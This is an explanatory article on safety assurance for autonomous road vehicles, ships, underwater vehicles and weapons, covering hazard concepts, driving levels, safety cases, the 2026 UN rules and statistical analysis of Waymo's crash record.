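# Safety assurance and operator control for autonomous systems that can kill

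## What are these systems, and how can they kill?

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines an autonomous system as a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. The definition fits road vehicles, aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles. People belong in it because even a driverless taxi has staff who check it, send it out, repair it and help it when it gets stuck. Autonomy changes how much of the action a person sees as it happens, and whether that person can still intervene.

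Most of these machines can kill because they are heavy or fast and move near people. But armed forces buy autonomous weapons to kill, and an accident with one usually means that the wrong person dies.

### Five systems

A robotaxi carries passengers and has no driver. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in several American cities. They can endanger anyone on the street as well as their passengers. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) mentions three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, but the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stationary. Stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. One Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na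 šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, though nobody was hurt.

A car with driver assistance has a person at the wheel who must keep watching the road, but the danger to pedestrians is much the same. In October 2026, a Tesla travelling at about 70 mph killed a man crossing a California freeway on foot, according to the L.A. Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The driver said the car was driving itself, but the police review is still preliminary.

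An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered craft that carries out its mission without continuous human control. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one that inspects a pipe or cable by following it. Under water it has no GPS, senses its surroundings by sonar, gets pushed about by currents, and can send or receive very little information. Few people are near it, so a death would take bad luck, such as a collision with a diver or a small boat, or a battery fire on the deck of the ship that recovers it. A large naval AUV could do more harm because it has more mass. Often nobody can tell an AUV to stop, and this sets AUVs apart more than their lethality does.

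A remotely supervised ship sails with a small crew or none while staff in a centre on shore monitor it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announces a currently non-mandatory code under which the master of such a cargo ship remains responsible for it, even from ashore. The people most at risk are the crews of other vessels. A loaded cargo ship can need a kilometre or more to stop, and it drifts once stopped.

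A loitering munition, one of many kinds of autonomous weapon, is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until its sensors, or a person watching through them, find a target. The warhead can also kill civilians and friendly troops near the target. The aircraft may have a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam.

The five differ most in whether anybody can reach them and in what a stop achieves.

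| System | Who is exposed | How death could occur | Person aboard? | Radio link? | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles | Collision; a stop in a dangerous place; a blocked ambulance | Passengers, but no driver | Normally yes | Usually, but not on rails, in fast traffic or in front of a fire engine |
| Car with driver assistance | The same people, and the driver | Collision that neither the feature nor the driver prevents | Yes, a driver who must supervise | Not needed for supervision | Usually, if the car gets clear of traffic |
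| AUV | Divers, crews of small boats and of the recovery ship | Collision; battery fire; damage to a gas pipe | No | Not while submerged; slow sound signals at best | Often, but it may drift, sink or surface under a ship |
| Remotely supervised ship | Crews of other vessels, any crew aboard, people in port | Collision, grounding, fire | Sometimes | Yes, and supervision depends on it | Not by itself: stopping is slow and the ship then drifts |
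| Autonomous weapon | The target, civilians, friendly troops | An intended strike, or a strike on the wrong target | No | Sometimes; an enemy may jam it | Only if the warhead is harmless when the weapon comes down |

### Hazard, risk and the limits of a design

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car that has left its lane or a ship without steering in a busy strait. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the main road-vehicle standards define these terms differently. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers only harm to people, and only when something malfunctions. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property, animals and the environment. Koopman and Widen would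 also include cases such as a robotaxi that stops to avoid a crash and delays a fire crew. They also object to treating risk as a single total. If automation halved road deaths overall but doubled the number of pedestrians killed, many people would still reject it.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The maker chooses the ODD, and regulators can further restrict where the system operates. California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways late in 2026, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports.

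Fallback is what the system or a person does when the system cannot continue its task safely, either because something has failed or because the system has reached the limit of its ODD. On the road, the goal is usually a stable stop, which engineers call the minimal risk condition.

An operator is a person who supervises or commands the system while it runs, on board or from a distance. The operating company is the organisation that runs the fleet and decides when and where it works. SAE International deliberately leaves "operator" undefined and divides the human roles into narrower ones: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant. The broader word is useful outside road traffic, for systems such as submarines that have no driver's seat.

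### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, defines the six levels commonly used to describe automated driving. The levels are based on who performs the driving task, which means steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events, but not choosing the destination.

- Level 0: the driver does everything. Warnings and momentary emergency braking do not change this.
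- Level 1: a feature either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: a feature does both at once, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the system performs the whole task within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system performs the whole task within its ODD, and the fallback too.
- Level 5: the same as level 4, without the limits of an ODD, wherever a human driver could manage.

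The main division is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the system may miss things by design because noticing them is the driver's job. SAE International does not class a brief lapse of this kind as a system failure if it comes from a known limit of the design. From level 3 upward, the product is an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the entire driving task, so failing to detect a pedestrian counts as the system's error.

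At level 3, a human must still take over when the system requests it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request and may sometimes stop safely unaided, but it cannot guarantee a safe stop. The person in the driver's seat can go to sleep only at level 4. The machine takes over watching the road at level 3 and responsibility for the fallback at level 4, but it is easy to assume that both duties move at level 3.

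The levels do not measure safety. A maker assigns the level based on its own design intent, and SAE International notes that nobody could work it out by observing the vehicle. The level also does not depend on what the human actually does, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. Everyday language blurs these distinctions, and SAE International's list of terms to avoid includes "autonomous" and "self-driving", the word in the L.A. Times headline about the Tesla. A feature that the person at the wheel has to supervise is driver assistance, even if it is called something else.

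### In, on and out of the loop

Ships and weapons have no SAE level, so their autonomy is described in cruder terms. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software security, summarizes them: a human *in* the loop approves each action, a human *on* the loop monitors a stream of actions and can step in, and a human *out* of the loop learns afterwards what happened.

A loitering munition can sit in any of these positions. Its operator may have to confirm every strike, may watch and be able to abort, or may launch it and lose contact. A remotely supervised ship has people on the loop while the link holds. An AUV's crew is in practice out of the loop once the vehicle dives. Robotaxis don't fit neatly into any of these positions. When a car meets something it cannot handle, staff can offer remote assistance, which means advising the car while it continues to drive itself. They are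 not there to catch each mistake as it happens, so they are out of the loop for a collision that develops in two seconds.

Research on driving also uses "loop" in a psychological sense, which causes some confusion. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes level 2 drivers who over-rely on the automation and disengage, leaving them "out of the loop" even with their hands near the wheel. These drivers are still nominally supervising the car, so designing a system with a human supervisor does not ensure that the person pays attention.

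### Four causes of death

Four causes can lead an automated vehicle to kill someone, and each calls for different safeguards.

A component fault is a departure of a part from its design, such as a failed radar, a stuck brake or a software bug. ISO 26262 addresses these faults, and the remedies are old and fairly well understood. They include better parts, self-checks and a backup computer.

A system can also misinterpret its surroundings while working exactly as designed. Koopman and Widen give the example of software that does not recognise a road worker in a yellow jacket as a person because its training images included too few people in yellow clothing. An inspection after a crash would find no broken parts, and a second computer running the same software would make the same mistake. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these shortfalls. The remedies are wider testing, different kinds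 of sensor and a narrower ODD.

Bad operation is when people mismanage or misuse a sound machine. For example, a company might send a vehicle out in weather outside its ODD, put off maintenance, or assign too many cars to one remote assistant, or a driver might read his phone. The remedies are training, staffing and audits, but designers share some of the responsibility. A driver who stops watching is a case of foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted. Under ISO 21448, designers are expected to prevent or contain it.

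In deliberate misuse, someone wants the harm, or at least wants the machine to do what it should not. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the Chinese use of one word for both safety and security, insists on keeping the two apart. Unlike a fault or a misjudgement, an attacker has a purpose and learns. Zhao imagines a forged software update that alters how a car's perception works. The maker's argument that the car is safe would then no longer hold, even if the maker had analysed every accidental hazard correctly. Locks and passwords help against outsiders, but not against a commander with full authority who sends a weapon against civilians. The safeguards against that are mostly law and discipline.

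Real cases can combine design and operational causes. Koopman and Widen describe an American recall after at least 14 crashes between emergency vehicles and cars using one driver-assistance system. The recall was not traced to a single reproducible defect, but drivers could use the feature outside its proper conditions, and it did too little to keep them watching.

### The missing driver

Safety engineers could long rely on the human driver as a safeguard. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how controllable it is. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that "controllability" here means the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The more easily a driver could do so, the less the equipment has to do.

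SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake that pulls a car slightly to the left. At level 2, the driver notices the drift and corrects it, or switches the feature off. At level 4, the system itself must detect the drift, steer against it and bring the car to a stop. Developers therefore have to design, build and test the detection and correction that the driver provides at level 2.

Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the truck-automation company Torc Robotics, propose to fill the gap by measuring whether the vehicle can hand over to its backup in time and how well people outside can anticipate what it will do. These are proposals to standards bodies, not requirements. They also replace only the driver's reflexes, which may be easier to replace than the rest of what a driver does.

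Koopman and Widen describe a driver's other duties. Drivers cope with things that no specification mentions, and recognise when conditions have become too bad to go on. They make way for a vehicle sounding its siren, or turn off early when they see smoke from a large fire ahead. They are also expected to obey the law, and to know when an emergency justifies bending an ordinary rule of the road. Designers of ordinary cars did not specify these duties because a human driver would carry them out.

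The human driver is still not a good safeguard. Koopman and Widen concede that people make all the mistakes they list for robotaxis, and removing the driver also removes the risk of drunk or tired driving. But human judgement is broader than whatever replaces it, so someone now has to think of each of the driver's duties in advance. Remote staff can take on some of these duties for a while, but Koopman and Widen think a large fleet cannot rely on them heavily.

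The driver also took the blame. Koopman and Widen borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person whose presence shields the equipment from blame when it fails. When nobody is driving, the maker and the operating company are left to take the blame.

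## How does a developer argue that a system is safe enough?

Before removing the driver, a developer has to explain why the vehicle will be acceptably safe without one, usually by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulators began requiring safety cases from hazardous chemical plants in the 1980s. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, credit Uber's self-driving unit with the first one for self-driving cars. Both worked for Edge Case Research, which reviewed Uber's framework and helps developers with their own, so they have an interest in the method.

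### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, which for Wagner and Carlan is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain (ODD). Nobody could check this claim without its context, which specifies the software version, the streets, the weather, and how much risk is acceptable.

The developer splits the top claim into sub-claims, and splits those again, until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. The evidence might be a track test, a simulation, an analysis of possible faults or an audit of the company. The developer also has to give an argument, which explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Many engineers draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has one shape for claims, another for the reasoning and a third for evidence.

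Wagner and Carlan divide their top claim into three: the organisation can be trusted, its engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously, and its staff operate the vehicle properly and deal with hazards discovered in service. They include the first claim because a reader must rely on the developer's own records for nearly everything else.

The evidence in a safety case makes its claim probable but doesn't prove it. A true claim can also become false without any change to the car, for instance when a city dims its street lights. Wagner and Carlan therefore want developers to revise the safety case after every change that affects safety, including software updates.

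A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A crash can show that a claim is false. A faulty test instrument can invalidate the evidence. Accurate evidence may also fail to support the claim, for example if the tests took place in summer and the claim covers winter. The developer can respond with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. If none of these is possible, the developer should leave the doubt in the document where a reviewer can see it.

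### A pedestrian behind a van

An imaginary developer claims that its robotaxi yields to a pedestrian who steps from behind a parked van at night. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The claim is false as it stands, because a person can step out so close that no car could stop. The distance a car needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 10 metres from 20 mph and about 20 metres from 30 mph. If the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, the slower car hits them at about 12 mph and the faster one at about 28 mph. Even a car that reacted instantly would hit them at about 18 mph if it had been travelling at 30. The speed at which the car approaches the van therefore matters more than its reactions.

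The developer narrows the claim to lit streets with a speed limit of 30 mph or less, in dry or wet weather. In those conditions, it claims that the robotaxi will not touch a pedestrian who steps out at least 12 metres ahead. "Pedestrian" includes children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. For anyone who appears closer than 12 metres, the developer claims only that the car brakes as hard as it can.

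| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: the car slows to 20 mph before it passes a parked van at night | Logs of night drives | The software takes the van for a wall and does not slow down |
| Detection: the car recognises a person within 0.2 seconds of the head or body coming into view | Labelled night-time recordings; track tests with dummies | The recordings contain few children in dark coats |
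| Prediction: the car expects the person to keep walking and decides to brake | Simulated crossings | Simulated pedestrians hesitate more often than real ones |
| Braking: the brakes bite within 0.3 seconds of recognition and slow the car at 7 m/s² | Brake tests on a track | A wet road allows only 4 m/s², so the car needs over 14 metres |
| Faults: no single fault stops the car from detecting the person or braking | Fault analysis; tests in which engineers disconnect parts | The cameras and the laser scanner share a power supply |
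| Operation: staff keep the sensors clean and the tyres in good condition | Depot records and audits | Staff skip the cleaning on busy nights |

The braking claim is the easiest to fix, because engineers can measure braking as often as they like and the car could slow to about 17 mph when the road is wet.

The argument is weakest at detection. At first, the sensors may pick up only a pedestrian's shoulder or hood, in poor light, next to a large object. The developer also has to show that misses are rare. Suppose the fleet meets such a pedestrian once every 100,000 miles, and the developer will accept one failure in 1,000 encounters, which would mean one collision in 100 million miles. Showing a failure rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 300 million miles of driving.

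So the developer stages the encounters on a track and in simulation. It can easily reach 3,000 runs, but the calculation only works if the staged encounters are a fair sample of real ones. If every run uses the same dummy in the same pale coat, the developer learns little about how the system responds to a child in a black coat, and more runs of the same kind do not help. This is the same problem as with Koopman and Widen's road worker in the yellow jacket.

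The defeaters in the table can also occur together. On a rainy night, the cameras see less, the road is slippery and the sensors get dirty. A developer who multiplied the separate failure rates as though the failures were independent would understate the risk.

Wagner and Carlan recommend a fault tree to keep track of all this. The collision is at the top, and the branches below show which combinations of conditions could cause it, with an expected rate for each. The conditions include situations in which the software fails although nothing is broken, such as when a pedestrian in a dark coat is in front of a dark van. The developer then attaches safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs, such as late detections. If the cars recognise pedestrians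 too late in one encounter in 200, when the developer allowed for one in 1,000, the argument has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

Wagner and Carlan accept that confidence in the indicators will be low at launch, because there is so little data, and that a violation may mean grounding the fleet. Late detections are also easier to count than missed ones. The car can record that it detected someone half a second late, but if it never detected the person, its log may contain no sign that anyone was there.

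The table applies to software that detects, predicts and brakes in separate steps. Some newer systems use a single AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a paper on these systems that Japan submitted to a UN working group in October 2026. Japan is concerned that engineers have little insight into the model's decisions, struggle to reproduce them and may be unable to find the cause of a crash. A developer of such a system could still test whether the car stops, but would find it harder to tell whether it stopped because it recognised a person.

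### What each standard contributes

ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, supports the table's claims about faults and brakes. It also requires a safety case that brings together the documents engineers produce as they work. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse, and supports the claims about detection and prediction.

In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider the two standards discussed above insufficient from level 3 upward. UL 4600 fills part of the gap with a long list of matters that a safety case must address, including infrastructure, software tools and the company's safety culture. Many entries are in effect prompts to consider a topic, and the standard does not prescribe, for example, how the car should brake. ISO/TS 5083 gives more engineering guidance, with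 design principles, risk criteria, validation measures and monitoring after launch. It also covers cybersecurity, which Wagner and Carlan's framework did not yet include.

The University of York developed two methods for building these arguments. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) applies to a single component trained on data, such as the pedestrian detector. The developer argues that the detector meets its safety requirement, and must justify the training data as well as the test results. For the robotaxi, this includes showing that the night-time recordings contain enough children in dark coats. But AMLAS starts from the requirement, so a detector could meet its 0.2-second limit even if safety on the street required a limit of 0.1 seconds.

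The requirement has to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle in its surroundings. The University of York's *SACE* gives guidance on this analysis to engineers and to reviewers, who can use it to judge whether the developer has done enough.

Other people control some of an automated vehicle's surroundings. For example, the city maintains the street lights, and a delivery company decides where its van stops. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a British body that writes guidelines for vehicle software, points out that no single organisation is responsible for making all these things work together. A developer can only state its assumptions about them and check whether they stay true.

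### How safe is safe enough?

A developer that follows all of these standards must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Wagner and Carlan note that ISO 21448 allows different kinds of criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and that what counts as "unreasonable" risk depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Regulators and researchers have proposed less flexible tests.

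Under the competent and careful driver test, the automated system must drive at least as well as a good human driver. One way to apply the test is to define a reference driver, a simple model with a fixed reaction time and braking force, and require the car to avoid every crash that the model avoids. Another is to judge the car's behaviour, for example whether it slowed down and left space as it approached a van. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposed explanation of the new UN rules, would allow either approach as long as the manufacturer explains its choice.

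A robotaxi judged against a reference driver can pass even if it hits a pedestrian it could have avoided. Suppose the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to start braking. From 20 mph, that driver needs about 16 metres to stop, and the robotaxi normally needs 10. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the robotaxi hits them because its software was slow, it still passes, because the reference driver would have hit them too.

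Positive risk balance requires an automated fleet to cause less total harm than human drivers would on the same roads. A robotaxi could be worse than people at spotting pedestrians behind vans and still pass, because it never drives drunk. Koopman and Widen's objection to single totals applies here, since the fleet may make some people safer while putting others at greater risk. Developers also cannot show a positive balance before launch, because the crash data do not exist yet. Wagner and Carlan propose relying on testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and feedback after launch, an approach they call positive trust balance. This is practical, but it relies on evidence that the developer worked carefully instead of evidence that the system causes little harm.

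British safety law has a third test, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. ALARP doesn't compare the system with human drivers, so if a heat-sensing camera would reveal the child in the dark coat at modest cost, the developer has to fit one even if its cars already outperform people. The test's weakness is that the developer is usually the one who puts a price on the improvement.

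A regulator could sensibly apply all three tests. The driver test catches a car that is bad at one thing, a fleet total catches many small failings that add up, and ALARP requires a company whose cars have passed both to reduce risk further where that is reasonably practicable.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, a set of processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk throughout the product's life. They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After launch, they must monitor their vehicles and report how they perform, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

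The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into law. Both texts apply from level 3 upward, so they exclude driver assistance.

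UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a March 2026 meeting at which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, quotes one requirement, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The draft set no stopping distance or detection rate, so a manufacturer has to propose such figures in its safety case and defend them.

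Testing is still compulsory and must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. The paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require the test scenarios to include normal driving, critical situations and failures. They also require the manufacturer to state how it measures "reasonable" coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and what target it has set. The authority then checks whether the three kinds of test together support the safety case.

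Driving on real roads is one of the three kinds of test the regulation requires, so Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven are "not evidence" under it. But the paragraphs Foretellix quotes do rule out a safety case that consists only of a large mileage figure. They would also require the imaginary developer to show how its trials covered dark coats, rain and different kinds of van.

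Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in the countries that objected. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

An official guide to both texts may come later than that. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. Authorities could therefore receive the first applications before they agree on how to judge a competent and careful driver.

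### Approval before sale, or afterwards

In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before selling a vehicle. Under Regulation No. 185, that authority reviews the safety case, audits the company and can run its own tests. The EU already required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems were free of unreasonable risk.

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and demand a recall if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe. Sidley points out that federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. As of May 2026, no federal standard for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. A company could therefore certify its robotaxi's brakes and airbags without certifying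 how the car responds to pedestrians behind vans. States can set their own limits, as California did on freeways.

The 2026 rules do not change this by themselves. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting a global regulation, and to explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley thought it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, with a comment period that runs until July 2027. China has gone further by publishing a mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4 in July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

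When a system needs approval before launch, reviewers can reject a bad safety argument before anyone gets hurt. Self-certification lets companies launch sooner, but leaves the public to discover more of the mistakes. An approval is only as good as the reviewers, though, and they depend heavily on the manufacturer's own tests and may know less about the software than the people who wrote it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules, and its advocacy director called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

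### When the safety case becomes paperwork

A developer starts writing a safety case already knowing what it will conclude. The developer has spent years on the vehicle and wants to launch it, so its engineers tend to collect evidence that the vehicle is safe and stop when they have enough.

The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 after an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case drawn up in the years before the crash should have caught the danger of fire. But the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. A robotaxi company with a long and clean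 record could easily make the same mistake.

The UK government's *RA1205* still requires a safety case for every military air system on the UK register, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. It is less clear whether safety cases prevent accidents, because researchers have written a great deal about how to structure and review them but very little about whether they work.

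Defenders of the method answer the charge of paperwork mainly by saying that an independent assessor should review the safety case and look for defeaters, instead of checking that every section is complete. UL 4600 includes independent assessment, and Regulation No. 185 gives that role to an authority. Wagner and Carlan published the upper levels of their argument and invited readers to attack it. But few developers publish the evidence beneath their claims, and in the van example the problem is in the evidence.

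*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a more systematic review in three stages. The assessor compares the developer's argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, and separately grades the quality of the evidence. Wagner used the method with several developers while they were still working on their vehicles. This is better than a single inspection at the end because the developers had time to fill the gaps.

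But the comparison can only reveal what is missing relative to the model, and one of Wagner's models is a framework he helped to write. If every developer uses the same template, any hazard it omits will be missing from all their arguments. An assessor of the imaginary robotaxi would learn more by testing it with a different van and a black coat on a wet night, and by asking to see the trials that the developer left out.

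## What do test miles and operating records prove?

A developer can only estimate how often its cars will hurt people until it launches them and can count the injuries and deaths. Injuries are common enough that a developer with a large fleet can learn something from the count within a year or two. Deaths are much rarer, so it needs far more miles to learn anything about them.

### No deaths in n miles

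Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone, and its true death rate is r per mile. It had a 1 − r chance of getting through any one mile without a death, so its chance of getting through all of them was

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A clean record is unlikely if the death rate r is high. The 95% upper limit on the death rate is the value of r at which the fleet had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting that chance, e^(−rn), to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. The same rule gave the 3,000 clean encounters in the example of the pedestrian behind the van.

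NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. At the same confidence level, a million miles without a death rules out only rates above 3 per million miles, about 270 times the national rate.

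*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, used the 2013 death rate to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The
answer was 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch. The required distance also increases as ordinary driving gets safer. NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles.

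By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance needed for the rule. But the rule applies only if there were no deaths, and the L.A. Times mentions three fatal crashes involving a Waymo. If all three happened within those miles and killed one person each, the 3 in 3/n becomes 7.75, and the upper limit is about 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles, or 2.6 times the national rate.

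This comparison is rough, with biases in both directions. It counts crashes in which the Waymo did not appear to be at fault, but the national rate includes fast rural roads where robotaxis do not go. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not think it has enough miles for a statistically significant one.

### Proving a 20% improvement

A developer that wants to show its cars are safer than human drivers, and by a modest amount, needs many more miles. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

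n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

where r₀ is the human death rate and r₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. If the fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate of 1.09, the answer is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the fleet about 99. Chance alone often moves a count of 99 by 10 or so, which is why the developer has to wait for numbers this large.

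The number of miles needed falls with the square of the gap between the fleet's death rate and that of human drivers, so small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A fleet that really caused 80% fewer deaths would have a better than 80% chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers within about 570 million miles.

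Google's fleet had 55 cars in 2016. Waymo now has nearly 4,000, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), and added about 50 million driverless miles between its last two quarterly reports. At that pace, it would still take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting the same improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles, which Waymo has passed.

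### Waymo's record

Waymo's own analysis covers ordinary streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's staff compare the crashes the company reported to the federal government, regardless of fault, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Waymo crashes, and number expected of human drivers |
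|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) | 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) | 80 and 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) | 3 and 58 |

The counts and intervals in the table are approximate calculations from Waymo's published figures. The intervals account only for random variation in the counts and treat the human benchmark rate as exactly known. If that rate is wrong, the true reduction could lie outside the intervals.

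Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. The journal's reviewers have not checked the later figures on Waymo's website, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

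The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which does not account for errors in judging which crashes would have been reported.

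IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The study's method was independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo.

By Waymo's own figures, most of the injury crashes its cars avoided were at intersections, where they had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The percentage reduction is smallest, at 48%, in rear-end collisions, where Waymo's cars had 88 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 169. Most of that reduction seems to come from not hitting the car ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

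### Is the comparison fair?

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Critics cited by Infobae argue that beating it mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But emergency braking can't easily explain Waymo's gains at intersections. According to Waymo, it halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes.

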